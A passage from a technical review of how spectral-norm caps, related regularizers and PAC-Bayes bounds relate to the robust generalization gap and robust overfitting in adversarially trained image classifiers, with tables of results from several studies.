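Test accuracy rose in 31 of the 42 combinations, stayed the same to the nearest point in 11 and fell in none. Losses were unlikely because the procedure could fall back on the uncapped network, as it did in three of the ordinary-training combinations. Only four of the ten ordinary-training combinations improved, by 1 to 5 points, so the cap helped much more under attack than without one.

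### Test accuracy gained and training accuracy lost

The robust gap can narrow because test accuracy rises or because training accuracy falls. For Inception under ℓ∞ PGD, the gap shrank by 44 points, from 50 to 6, but 36 of those points came from lower training accuracy. For AlexNet under ℓ2 PGD, the gap shrank by 19 points, 12 of which came from higher test accuracy.

Averaged over the 20 adversarial combinations on CIFAR-10, the generalization gap fell from 41.6 points to 23.0. Test accuracy rose by 8.0 points, which is substantial but less than half of this fall, and training accuracy dropped by 10.7. In the four ℓ∞ combinations, lower training accuracy accounts for more than three quarters of the narrowing.

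The lost training accuracy doesn't matter to a user, who only cares about new images. The table gives little evidence that networks that memorized less also did better on new images, which would have made the loss a good sign. Across the same 20 combinations, the correlation between training accuracy lost and test accuracy gained is only about 0.1. In the eight combinations where training accuracy held steady or rose, test accuracy still rose by 5.9 points on average.

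Some of the gains seem to come from better optimization. A cap cannot raise the best training accuracy a network could reach, because every capped network is also a possible uncapped network. Yet with one hidden layer and the fast gradient method on MNIST, the cap raised training accuracy from 88% to 100%, so training must have found a better solution with the cap. Test accuracy rose by 8 points while the generalization gap widened from 0 to 4 points, so judging the cap by the gap would count this clear improvement as a failure.

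A plain ReLU network can still fit the training data under the cap, even if its training accuracy falls. Rescaling such a network doesn't change its predicted labels, so the network with 99% training accuracy has a capped version that is just as accurate. Training under the cap finds a different network, perhaps because widening many margins reduces the loss more than fitting the last few difficult images.

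The WRM results need separate treatment because the size of WRM perturbations depends on the network's gradients, which the cap changes. The accuracies before and after the cap therefore measure resistance to perturbations of different sizes.

### Other regularizers and a looser cap

Farnia and colleagues compared their cap on each layer's spectral norm with three common regularizers on AlexNet, using ℓ2 PGD on CIFAR-10. They also tried the version of spectral normalization that limits only the spectral norm of each convolution's reshaped kernel.

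| Method | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 48% | 52 |
| Cap on the full convolution | 92% | 60% | 32 |
| Cap on the kernel only | 100% | 55% | 45 |
| Weight decay | 84% | 55% | 29 |
| Batch normalization | 100% | 54% | 46 |
| Dropout | 99% | 52% | 47 |

Weight decay gave the smallest gap, and the cap on the full convolution gave the highest validation accuracy, 5 points above weight decay. The comparison favours the cap, because Farnia and colleagues tuned it over several values but give only one strength for weight decay (0.0005) and one dropout rate (0.8). If they measured validation accuracy on the same 500 images they used to choose the cap, the cap's figure is also slightly too high. This effect is probably small, judging by the cap's test accuracy of 62%.

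The kernel-only version achieved 7 of the 12 points of improvement, although it left the norms of the convolutional layers far above the cap. The generalization gap was 52 points without a cap, 45 with norms of about 7.6 and 32 with norms of 1.60. This fits the idea that smaller norms reduce the gap, though only three networks were compared. The comparison does not show that the kernel-only method is worse once tuned, because Farnia and colleagues reused the cap of 1.60 that they had selected for their own method. A kernel cap of about 0.33 might have brought the layer norms down to the same level.

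Networks trained with both the cap and adversarial training were also more robust than those with either alone. With ordinary training, the cap made AlexNet more resistant to all three attacks, but less so than adversarial training did.

### Random labels

Farnia and colleagues also trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. A network can fit random labels only by memorizing them, so its test accuracy stays near 10%. This experiment is closely related to Rademacher complexity.

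Adversarial training alone only slightly slowed the fitting of random labels. Adding spectral normalization made both random and true labels much harder to fit. At the spectral norm caps chosen by validation, the network fit random labels poorly but performed as well as or better than it did without normalization on test images with true labels.

The cap therefore hinders memorization more than it hinders learning the real pattern, at least over these training runs. A rescaled network could still fit the random labels under the cap, so the test shows only that gradient descent with the cap memorizes more slowly or stops at a solution that memorizes less.

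### Running time

The cap adds little to the time adversarial training takes. For 40 passes through CIFAR-10 on a single graphics card, AlexNet took 229 seconds with ordinary training and 283 with the cap, or 24% more. PGD training took 2,917 seconds without the cap and 3,077 with it, or 5% more. Each PGD update already includes 15 attack steps, so one more round of power iteration adds proportionally little time. Measuring the full convolution took between 2% less and 11% more time than measuring only the kernel.

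Inception is an exception, since its training time under ℓ2 PGD fell from 9,994 to 6,082 seconds with spectral normalization. The ratios were similar for the other two attacks. Adding an operation should not make a training step faster, so something else probably differed between those runs.

### Limits of the 2018 evidence

The networks were weak by current standards. With ordinary training, the 2018 ResNet classified 80% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while the ResNet-18 that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny trained as a baseline in 2025 reached 94.8%. The 2018 baseline also had no other regularizer, which left more room for any regularizer to help. Weight decay alone gave a gain of 7 points, and nobody knows how much spectral normalization would have added to that.

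The attacks were also weak. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that when Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published defences in 2020, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, and more than 10 points lower for 13. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained with a variant of the fast gradient method had 51.3% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack. That 9-point difference is about as large as the average gain from the cap in 2018.

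The fast-gradient results are the least reliable. In the same 2025 paper, networks trained with the plain one-step ℓ∞ attack at 8 brightness levels out of 255 kept 84.9% clean accuracy but had 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network can therefore score well against the one-step attack without being robust.

Weak attacks may have made the cap's benefit look larger or smaller than it is. A stronger attack would increase the cap's advantage if PGD's gradients were more misleading on the uncapped networks, because the baseline's accuracy would fall more, and would shrink it if they were more misleading on the capped networks. Only testing both kinds of network with a stronger attack could show which is the case.

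The 2018 comparison also used accuracies from the end of training, without an early-stopped baseline. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes how test robustness often peaks earlier and then falls, so stopping sooner might have produced part of the gain. The table has one figure per combination and no spread over repeated runs. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone cannot explain a gain of 10 points, but a gain of 1 or 2 could easily be noise.

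### A penalty on correlated weights

Several later methods start from the same kind of bound but regularize something other than the spectral norms of the weights. The most thoroughly tested, *S2O* (2026), allows the noise in different weights to be correlated, whereas the earlier PAC-Bayes proofs add independent noise to each weight. The resulting bound is tighter when the correlation matrices have small spectral norms and large determinants.

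Computing these correlations directly would take too much memory, so the method approximates them from the activations that enter a layer. It penalizes the squared Frobenius norm of the approximate correlation matrix, for both clean and attacked images, with strength α. In the experiments, the penalty applies only to the last layer.

The bound is only loosely linked to the penalty. Whoever writes a PAC-Bayes proof can always choose uncorrelated noise. A correlation matrix has its smallest spectral norm and largest determinant when there is no correlation, so this choice already gives the smallest penalty in the theorem. Changing the network's activations can improve on it only through the weights, so the method's success would be only weak evidence for the bound.

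The experiments are much closer to current practice than those of 2018. The table gives results for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks of 8 brightness levels. The training, test and gap columns use PGD with 20 steps.

| Penalty strength α | Training, PGD | Test, PGD | Gap | Test, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 62.33% | 52.77% | 9.56 | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 61.99% | 53.82% | 8.17 | 48.5% |
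| 0.1 | 61.50% | 55.11% | 6.39 | 48.3% |
| 0.2 | 60.27% | 54.59% | 5.68 | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 59.36% | 54.24% | 5.12 | 46.5% |
| 0.4 | 58.41% | 52.92% | 5.49 | 46.7% |

At α = 0.1 the PGD gap narrows by 3.2 points, 2.3 of which come from higher test accuracy. At α = 0.3 it narrows by 4.4 points, but 3.0 of those come from lower training accuracy. Choosing α by the smallest PGD gap would select α = 0.3, which has the lowest AutoAttack accuracy in the table, below that of the network without the penalty.

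The baseline in these experiments was trained with weight decay on randomly cropped and flipped images. Its generalization gap was 9.6 points, compared with 49 for the 2018 AlexNet under ℓ2 PGD, so spectral normalization had a much smaller gap to reduce.

The benefit also varies with the training method. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that discourages differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a wide residual network trained with TRADES from 52.7% to 54.1%. When training also included adversarial changes to the weights, the penalty lowered accuracy slightly, from 56.2% to 55.9%. With the same training method on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it raised accuracy from 28.5% to 29.9%. For a network already trained with a million generated images, the gain on CIFAR-10 was 0.4 points.

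*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* applies another penalty derived from a bound and also reports results under AutoAttack. It mainly improves accuracy on the class where accuracy is lowest. After two epochs of fine-tuning, average accuracy stayed level or fell slightly, so the method mostly redistributes robustness between classes.

### Spectral limits without adversarial training

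Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny used FastClip to clip the spectral norm of every convolutional and fully connected layer of a ResNet-18 to 1. The tests used 50-step PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change to the input that raises a wrong class's score above the correct one's. All of these networks had ordinary training on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
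| No clipping | 94.8% | 22.2% | 13.9% |
| FastClip, with batch normalization | 95.3% | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| FastClip, without batch normalization | 92.1% | 41.4% | 56.3% |
| Kernel-only division, without batch normalization | 88.8% | 35.2% | 48.5% |

Clipping gained only 2 points under PGD when the network kept batch normalization, which restored much of the stretching. Clipping and removing batch normalization together gained 19 points. Some of that gain may have come from removing batch normalization, since the table has no unclipped network without it for comparison. But clipping also seems to have its own effect, because in a separate experiment on ResNet-18 networks without batch normalization, robust accuracy rose as the clipping value fell.

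PGD accuracy for DLA, which needed batch normalization to train, went from 21.7% to 22.5% with clipping, a change within the variation between runs. Clipping the convolutions may have little benefit in networks that depend on batch normalization. Clipping also made adversarial examples for one clipped network more likely to fool other clipped networks.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison, since its two networks have the same clean accuracy of 45% on CIFAR-10. Their Lipschitz bounds are 15.2 and 7,618.8. On 2,000 test images, the network with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy as the ℓ2 radius grew. The networks also used different optimizers, Muon and AdamW, which might explain part of the difference.

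Muon replaces each gradient matrix with one whose singular values are all close to 1. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) proves that this, together with weight decay, bounds the spectral norm of every layer. Each step can add at most the learning rate to the norm, while weight decay removes an amount proportional to the norm, so the norm cannot grow past one divided by the weight decay. A weight decay of 0.1 gives a bound of 10, which is much looser than the 1.60 that Farnia and colleagues used for AlexNet and would allow a stretching factor of 100,000 over five layers.

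The choice of layers to penalize also matters. *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* (Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) compares a penalty on all layers with one that leaves out the last. In a tiny network with two-dimensional inputs, the all-layer penalty mainly shrank the last layer's weights and barely moved the decision boundary, as one would expect if a network can reduce much of the penalty by lowering its scores. Leaving out the last layer widened the margins.

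On MNIST, Yang and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer and searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would alter each of 1,000 test predictions. Leaving the last layer out of the penalty increased the size of this change more than penalizing every layer did, and reduced clean accuracy less. Farnia and colleagues capped every layer, and no one has compared the two choices in adversarial training.

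These experiments report robustness only on test images, so none of them measures a robust gap. They show that limiting spectral norms can make a network less sensitive to attack, but this could happen without any change in how well robustness carries over from training to test data.

### Vision transformers under AutoAttack

*SpecFormer* (2024) comes closest to repeating the 2018 test on modern networks. It uses vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them with attention layers. The method penalizes the squared spectral norms of the three weight matrices in each attention layer. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then adversarially trained for 40 epochs.

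For the larger networks, AutoAttack accuracy at a radius of 8 brightness levels changed as follows. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 48.3% → 48.8% | 26.1% → 22.8% | 64.4% → 62.0% |
| DeiT-S | 47.3% → 48.0% | 25.1% → 25.5% | 65.6% → 65.8% |
| ConViT-S | 35.2% → 36.9% | 12.3% → 14.2% | 60.2% → 65.4% |

Seven of the nine accuracies rose, most by less than 2 points, and the other two fell by 2 to 3 points. These changes are much smaller than the 2018 gains, although the penalty is weaker than a hard cap and does not apply to all layers.

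The results for smaller networks are hard to interpret. A small transformer without the penalty had 46.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but only 35.5% under 20 steps of PGD. AutoAttack includes two stronger versions of PGD, and an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. The AutoAttack score being about 11 points higher suggests that the two evaluations differed in some other way.

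*SpecFormer* does not report accuracy on attacked training images, so readers cannot calculate the robust generalization gap or tell how much of any change in it comes from higher test accuracy and how much from lower training accuracy. No one has yet done a full modern repeat of the 2018 experiment, which would cap the spectral norm of every layer during adversarial training, compare the result with a well-regularized, early-stopped baseline, and measure both training and test accuracy under AutoAttack.

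## Whether spectral complexity explains the larger robust gap

In the bound of Xiao and colleagues, an attack on images adds only a few percent to the penalty, but the measured robust gap is several times the clean gap. They suggest that the rest of the difference comes from the trained weights, because adversarial training produces networks with a larger spectral complexity Φ and smaller margins. This explanation depends on the third premise, that the bound tracks the measured gap.

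### Gaps and bounds for VGG-19

Xiao and colleagues computed both for VGG-19, a convolutional network with 19 layers of weights. The ordinary rows describe networks trained on clean images, and the robust rows describe networks with adversarial training under attack.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean gap, ordinary training | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
| Robust gap, adversarial training | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |
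| Growth of the gap | 8.6 times | 5.6 times | 3.3 times |
| Ordinary bound | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 3.41 × 10¹¹ |
| Robust bound | 3.23 × 10⁴ | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ | 1.66 × 10¹³ |
| Growth of the bound | 2.4 times | 45 times | 49 times |

The gap and the bound both rise on every data set, as the explanation predicts. But the gap grows by the largest factor on MNIST, where the bound grows least. Part of this mismatch is a ceiling effect. A gap cannot exceed 100 points, so the clean gap on CIFAR-100 could grow at most 4.2 times. Measured in points, the gaps widen by 8.5, 42.2 and 55.2, which ranks the data sets in the same order as the growth of the bounds. The table therefore rules out a gap proportional to the bound, but not a looser relationship.

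Comparisons across data sets support the explanation less well. The robust gap on MNIST and the clean gap on CIFAR-10 are almost equal, yet their bounds differ by a factor of about 41,000. The robust network on CIFAR-10 has a smaller bound than the ordinary network on CIFAR-100, but more than twice the gap. Interpolating between the two ordinary networks on a logarithmic scale gives an expected gap of about 18 points at the robust CIFAR-10 network's bound, but that network's actual gap is 51 points. The comparison is rough because the data sets differ in difficulty and number of classes, but it suggests that adversarial training widens the gap by more than the rise in the bound would predict.

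All six bounds are vacuous; the smallest is 13,300. They might still rank networks correctly, but a product over 19 layers greatly magnifies small differences. The bound grows about 45-fold on CIFAR-10, and a 22% increase in each layer's spectral norm would be enough to produce that growth if the margins stayed the same. Xiao and colleagues describe finding smaller norm-based bounds as an open problem for ordinary training as well.

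### Separating the weights from the attack

The clean gap of an ordinary network and the robust gap of an adversarially trained one differ in two ways, since both the weights and the inputs change. Xiao, Fan and colleagues measured all four combinations for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, in separate runs from those above:

| | Gap on clean images | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.45 points | 0 points |
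| Adversarial training | 26.34 points | 58.90 points |

The ordinary network has a robust gap of zero because it misclassified every attacked image in both the training and the test set, so this does not show that it generalizes well.

Changing the weights accounts for the increase from 10.45 to 26.34, and attacking the same network, with Φ unchanged, raises it further to 58.90. The second increase is about two thirds of the total in points, though the two are similar as ratios (2.5 and 2.2). By either measure, a large part of the increase occurs with Φ fixed, so a larger Φ alone cannot explain it.

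Margins might explain the second step. If the gap were proportional to √Φ/γ, the network's margins on clean images would have to be about 2.2 times its robust margins. That is plausible, but Xiao, Fan and colleagues measured the margins of adversarially trained networks only under attack.

They attribute the larger robust gap to a factor other than spectral complexity, by which their robust bound exceeds the ordinary one. They consider this factor inherent to adversarial training. Most of it is the network's width h, but later proofs for the same worst-case loss avoid this width term, so the term comes from the method of proof and cannot cause a gap.

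### Normalized margins

Dividing each margin by √Φ gives a normalized margin that stays the same when the weights are rescaled. If one network's normalized margins are all ten times another's, its penalty is ten times smaller for the same training term.

Farnia and colleagues used normalized margins to check whether the capacity term in their bounds correlates with actual generalization. For AlexNet, spectral normalization tightened the bound about 100,000-fold with adversarial training and about 100-fold with ordinary training. It narrowed the generalization gap by 19 points under ℓ2 PGD but not at all with ordinary training. Both the bound and the gap therefore improved more with adversarial training, which favours the premise.

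However, the two factors are not on the same scale. For the adversarial cases, Farnia and colleagues normalized with their own complexity terms, which rescaling alone can reduce. A fairer test would divide robust margins by the ordinary √Φ, as the later theorem allows. The result for ordinary training does not have this problem, and counts against the premise.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues also compared margins, setting γ to the 5th percentile of the margins over the training set. Adversarially trained networks had smaller margins under attack than ordinary networks had on clean images, and the same was true at the 1st and 3rd percentiles. They consider the margins' contribution to the larger gap modest compared with that of the weight norms.

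### Weight norms after adversarial training

The weight-norm evidence comes from 88 VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Xiao, Fan and colleagues trained each network for 200 epochs, using 20-step ℓ∞ PGD with a radius of 8/255 for adversarial training. The product of the layers' Frobenius norms, divided by the margin, was consistently larger after adversarial training.

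This supports the claim about Φ only indirectly, because a Frobenius norm can grow when many small singular values grow and the largest stays the same. The Frobenius norm equals the spectral norm in a layer with only one nonzero singular value, but is ten times the spectral norm in a layer with 100 equal singular values. The VGG-19 bounds are more direct evidence, since they use Φ itself.

A comparison between training methods also cannot show that large norms cause large gaps. Xiao, Fan and colleagues hypothesize that networks with small norms may be unable to fit the attacked training images, so training has to reach larger norms. If so, a harder training task would raise the norms and leave more room for memorization, and the norms and the gap would rise together even if larger norms did not widen the gap.

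Using weight decay to change the norms deliberately is a better test. Adding it to adversarial training lowered both the product of norms and the robust gap. Xiao, Fan and colleagues then varied its strength from 0.001 to 0.009. The norms fell steadily, and the gap was smallest at strengths of about 0.003 to 0.007. But training error rose over the same range, and at 0.009 the network had 90% error on both training and test images, no better than guessing among ten classes.

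The best weight decay strength they found for robust accuracy was 0.0005, well below the range that minimized the gap. Stronger weight decay therefore narrowed the gap by making the network fit the training images less well. The experiment supports a causal link between weight norms and the gap, but it doesn't suggest that the smallest norms give the best robustness on new images. Weight decay also did not bring adversarial training down to the level of ordinary training. The lowest value Xiao, Fan and colleagues report, apparently for the product of norms divided by the margin, is 6.01 × 10¹², compared with 1.90 × 10¹² for an ordinarily trained network.

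### Adversarial training as a penalty on local stretching

If adversarial training raises the layers' norms, it might seem to make networks more sensitive to their inputs. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved that one form of it does the reverse near the data. Around an input x, a ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off. Its local matrix is the Jacobian

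```
J(x)  =  W_L · A_(L−1) · W_(L−1) · … · A₁ · W₁
```

where each A is the diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that stands for a ReLU layer near x. The spectral norm of J(x) is the most the network can stretch a small perturbation of that particular input.

Suppose an attacker tries to move the score vector as far as possible with an ℓ2 perturbation. If the whole ball of radius ε lies in one linear region, then

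```
max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of  ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖  =  ε · σ(J(x))
```

Adding this maximum to the training loss penalizes the spectral norm of J(x) at each training example. The attack algorithm also computes the norm in a familiar way. The gradient of ‖J(x)δ‖ points along JᵀJδ. If the PGD step is extremely long, the old δ no longer matters, and projecting back onto the ball gives

```
δ  ←  ε · JᵀJδ / ‖JᵀJδ‖
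```

This is power iteration, applied to the local matrix of the whole network instead of a single layer. The theorem also covers ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, both for the attack and for distances between scores. For some pairs of norms, such as an ℓ∞ attack with ℓ2 distances between scores, computing the matrix's norm exactly is NP-hard, so the equivalence is between two iterative procedures that may both fail to find the maximum.

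The equivalence is exact only if the attack maximizes the distance between clean and attacked scores, takes infinitely long steps, and uses a radius small enough to stay in one linear region. Adversarial training as people usually practise it does not meet these conditions. With cross-entropy, the attacker pushes the scores in a direction that depends on the current class probabilities, which need not be the direction of greatest stretch. However, Roth and colleagues found that in adversarially trained networks the linear approximation remained good up to the radius used in training.

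### How local stretching can fall while the norms rise

Like the Lipschitz constant, the spectral norm of J(x) can be far below the product of the layers' spectral norms. A one-dimensional example shows how the two can move apart. Take a training example of one class at x = 1 and one of the other class at x = −1, with an attack radius of 0.5, and compare two ReLU networks whose output is positive for the first class:

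```
gradual:  f(x) = ReLU(x + 2) − 2
steep:    f(x) = ReLU(4x + 1) − ReLU(4x − 1) − 1
```

The gradual network outputs x for inputs above −2. The steep network outputs −1 up to x = −0.25, rises to 1 at x = 0.25, and stays there.

| | Gradual | Steep |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the training examples | 1 | 0 |
| Margin | 1 | 1 |
| Robust margin | 0.5 | 1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 1 | 8 |
| √Φ divided by the robust margin | 2.8 | 11.3 |

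The steep network is better by any local measure. No allowed perturbation changes its output, and its robust margin is twice as large. But its normalized complexity is four times as high, because its output has to make the whole change between classes within a narrow strip that contains no data. Adversarial training favors this shape, which may be one reason it raises the product of norms.

The example separates two possible explanations for the robust gap. Large norms may cause it, or it may depend on whether the flat regions around the training images also contain the test images and their perturbed versions. If they do, the robust gap is small however steep the function is elsewhere. Φ cannot be used to check this, because its value is the same wherever the test images lie. Roth and colleagues similarly point out that a global limit on stretching automatically holds for test images too,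 but may mostly restrict the function where no images occur.

Their measurements partly fit the second picture. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and computed the singular values of its local matrix, up to the last hidden layer, at 200 test images and at attacked versions of them. Adversarial training and a direct penalty on the norm of J(x) both lowered the singular values considerably, and the two methods gave equal robust accuracy. Both also enlarged the linear regions around test images but did not affect those around random points far from any image.

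Roth and colleagues also tried Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on each layer's spectral norm, with its strength set so that clean accuracy matched that of adversarial training. The penalty left the local singular values almost unchanged and added little robustness. This is weaker evidence against layer-wise control than it seems, because the networks used batch normalization, which can undo a limit on the weights.

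None of this measures the robust gap. The singular values come from test images, so they show that reduced stretching carries over to new data to some extent. Checking whether it carries over fully would require the same measurement on training images. The reported rise in weight norms comes from different networks, so it is an inference from two studies that lower local stretching and higher layer norms occur together.

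### Robust bounds below 100%

Some robust bounds are not vacuous, but they apply to different classifiers. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, computed bounds below 1 for convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 attacks. These networks have random noise in both their inputs and their weights.

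The input noise makes robustness easy to check. Randomized smoothing, a method from earlier work on certified robustness, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the class the network chooses most often. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of copies assigned to that class. If p is above one half, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than s·z(p) can change the result, where z(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With s = 0.5 and an attack radius of 0.25, a share of 69% is enough. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues count a training example as correct only if the returned class is right and its share is high enough. The resulting loss is never below the worst-case loss, so they can evaluate it without an attack algorithm.

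The weight noise allows a direct use of PAC-Bayes theory. For the average over noisy networks, with probability at least 1 − η,

```
kl( robust training loss ‖ robust test loss )  ≤  ( KL + ln(2√n/η) ) / n

where  kl(q ‖ p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))
```

The prior can be centred on the network's starting weights. The bound on the test loss is the largest value that satisfies the inequality.

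The three-layer example network from the earlier PAC-Bayes calculation shows why this can work. The proof could guarantee stable scores only for noise of about 0.000075 per weight, and the penalty was about 1,860. Suppose the network keeps a robust training loss of 20% even with noise of 0.03 per weight, and that training moved its weights by a total squared distance of 12 from their starting values. KL is then 12/(2 × 0.03²), or about 6,700. With 50,000 examples and η = 0.05, the test loss is at most about 45%.

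The improvement comes from measuring the network's tolerance to noise instead of deducing it from a product of spectral norms. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues note that their bound has the inverse of the noise size where the bound of Xiao and colleagues has this product. They argue that the two quantities are closely related, because averaging over noisy weights smooths the loss. But their result does not show that Φ explains the robust gap, since a network can have a large Φ and still tolerate noise well.

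The guarantee covers only ℓ2 attacks, and it applies to a random, smoothed network, not the single network that ordinary adversarial training produces. The network has to be trained to make the bound small, and evaluating the loss takes many noisy copies of every image for each sampled network. Noise in the weights can also reduce robustness. For a linear classifier, they proved that it raises the average worst-case loss above that of the noise-free weights. A workshop version, *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions*, attributes the fact that PAC-Bayes bounds often become vacuous under attack to the higher training loss.

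An earlier paper, *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), relaxed the attack instead. It gives non-vacuous bounds for a weighted majority vote of classifiers that is robust to attacks on average. Average robustness is weaker than robustness to the worst perturbation within the radius, so those bounds do not limit the robust error in the sense used here.

For clean images, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports error bounds below 1 for 30 unmodified ImageNet networks with up to 600 million parameters. For one large vision transformer with a validation error of 20%, the bound is 30%. The bound's computable penalty depends on how the training images are spread over regions of the input space, not on the network. As stated, the bound cannot hold for a network fitted to those same images. A network that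 has memorized random labels has no training error and nearly 100% test error on ImageNet's thousand classes, yet the formula would give it the same small penalty as the transformer.

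## Robust overfitting

Most of the comparisons of norms and gaps so far concern networks at the end of training. In adversarial training, it is often better to stop earlier because of robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls while the training loss keeps improving. This decline often begins well before training ends, and an explanation of the robust gap based on weight norms should account for its timing.

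### A wide gap and a late fall

A robust gap can widen while a network is getting better. Take an invented network and measure it at three epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data:

| | Epoch 90 | Epoch 105 | Epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training accuracy | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| Robust test accuracy | 45% | 55% | 47% |
| Robust gap | 5 points | 10 points | 43 points |

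The generalization gap doubles between epochs 90 and 105, but test accuracy also rises by ten points. Robust overfitting happens only after that. The gap then grows by another 33 points, 8 from falling test accuracy and 25 from rising training accuracy, so robust overfitting accounts for a small part of the growth.

Preventing the drop in robust test accuracy late in training doesn't close the generalization gap. Xiao, Fan and colleagues note that with methods from 2020 and 2021 that reduced overfitting, training accuracy was still roughly 80% and test accuracy roughly 60%.

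### How far robust accuracy falls

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured the fall on four data sets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they trained residual networks with ten-step PGD for 200 epochs, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. The radius was 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks and 128/255 for ℓ2 attacks, with pixels between 0 and 1. For ImageNet they continued training two robust networks that other researchers had released, with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. (The paper gives three different values for the ℓ2 radius there.)

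The table shows accuracies, converted from their error rates. "Best" is the highest robust test accuracy at any epoch, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

| Data | Attack | Best robust | Final robust | Fall | Clean accuracy, best epoch → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 | 89.8% → 90.0% |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 | 92.8% → 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 | 86.1% → 86.6% |
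| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 | 88.7% → 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 | 52.7% → 54.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 | 62.5% → 60.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 | 63.0% → 49.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 | 59.9% → 36.8% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. Clean accuracy rose slightly from that point on, so it gave no sign of the overfitting. Robust accuracy fell most on ImageNet, but those falls are the hardest to interpret because clean accuracy collapsed too, and the final robust accuracies under the ℓ∞ attack had a standard deviation of about 9 points.

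Robust accuracy can fall without a cut in the learning rate. On SVHN the fall began before any cut, and under ℓ2 attacks it began after the ninth epoch. Those runs started at a learning rate of 0.01, which the CIFAR runs reach only at epoch 100, so Rice and colleagues suspect that a low enough learning rate triggers the fall. They also tried lowering the rate gradually. This smoothed the curves, but robust accuracy still fell, and its peak was always lower than with one sharp cut.

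Network size didn't explain the fall in robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues varied the width of a residual network and found that final robust accuracy was clearly below the best at every width. Among the larger networks, extra width improved both figures. Longer training and a larger network both let a model fit more complicated functions, but only longer training reduced robust accuracy.

Robust overfitting also differs from the failure of one-step training described earlier, where a network resists the one-step attack but has no defence against PGD. That failure can be detected on the training images by using a stronger attack. Robust overfitting occurs under the same attack used in training and appears only on held-out data.

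### Early stopping against other remedies

The obvious remedy for robust overfitting is to keep the weights from the best epoch. Choosing that epoch by test accuracy would bias the result, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and chose the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on them. For an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, that epoch had a robust test accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the epoch that was best on the test set, so the bias was small in this case.

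They then compared early stopping with several regularizers, using the same network and the same ℓ∞ attack, and tuning the strength of each regularizer:

| Method | Final robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| Weight decay | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout (blanking a square of each image) | 51.2% | 53.3% |
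| Mixup (blending pairs of images and labels) | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 52.9% | 59.8% |

No method finished training with higher accuracy than early stopping. The extra images clearly helped when combined with early stopping, but without it, final accuracy varied by more than 4 points between epochs. The weight decay row is the most relevant to an argument about norms. With weight decay, the network peaked slightly above early stopping but then lost 8.8 points. Rice and colleagues found that neither penalty on the weights could prevent this drop unless it was so strong that the network fitted poorly.

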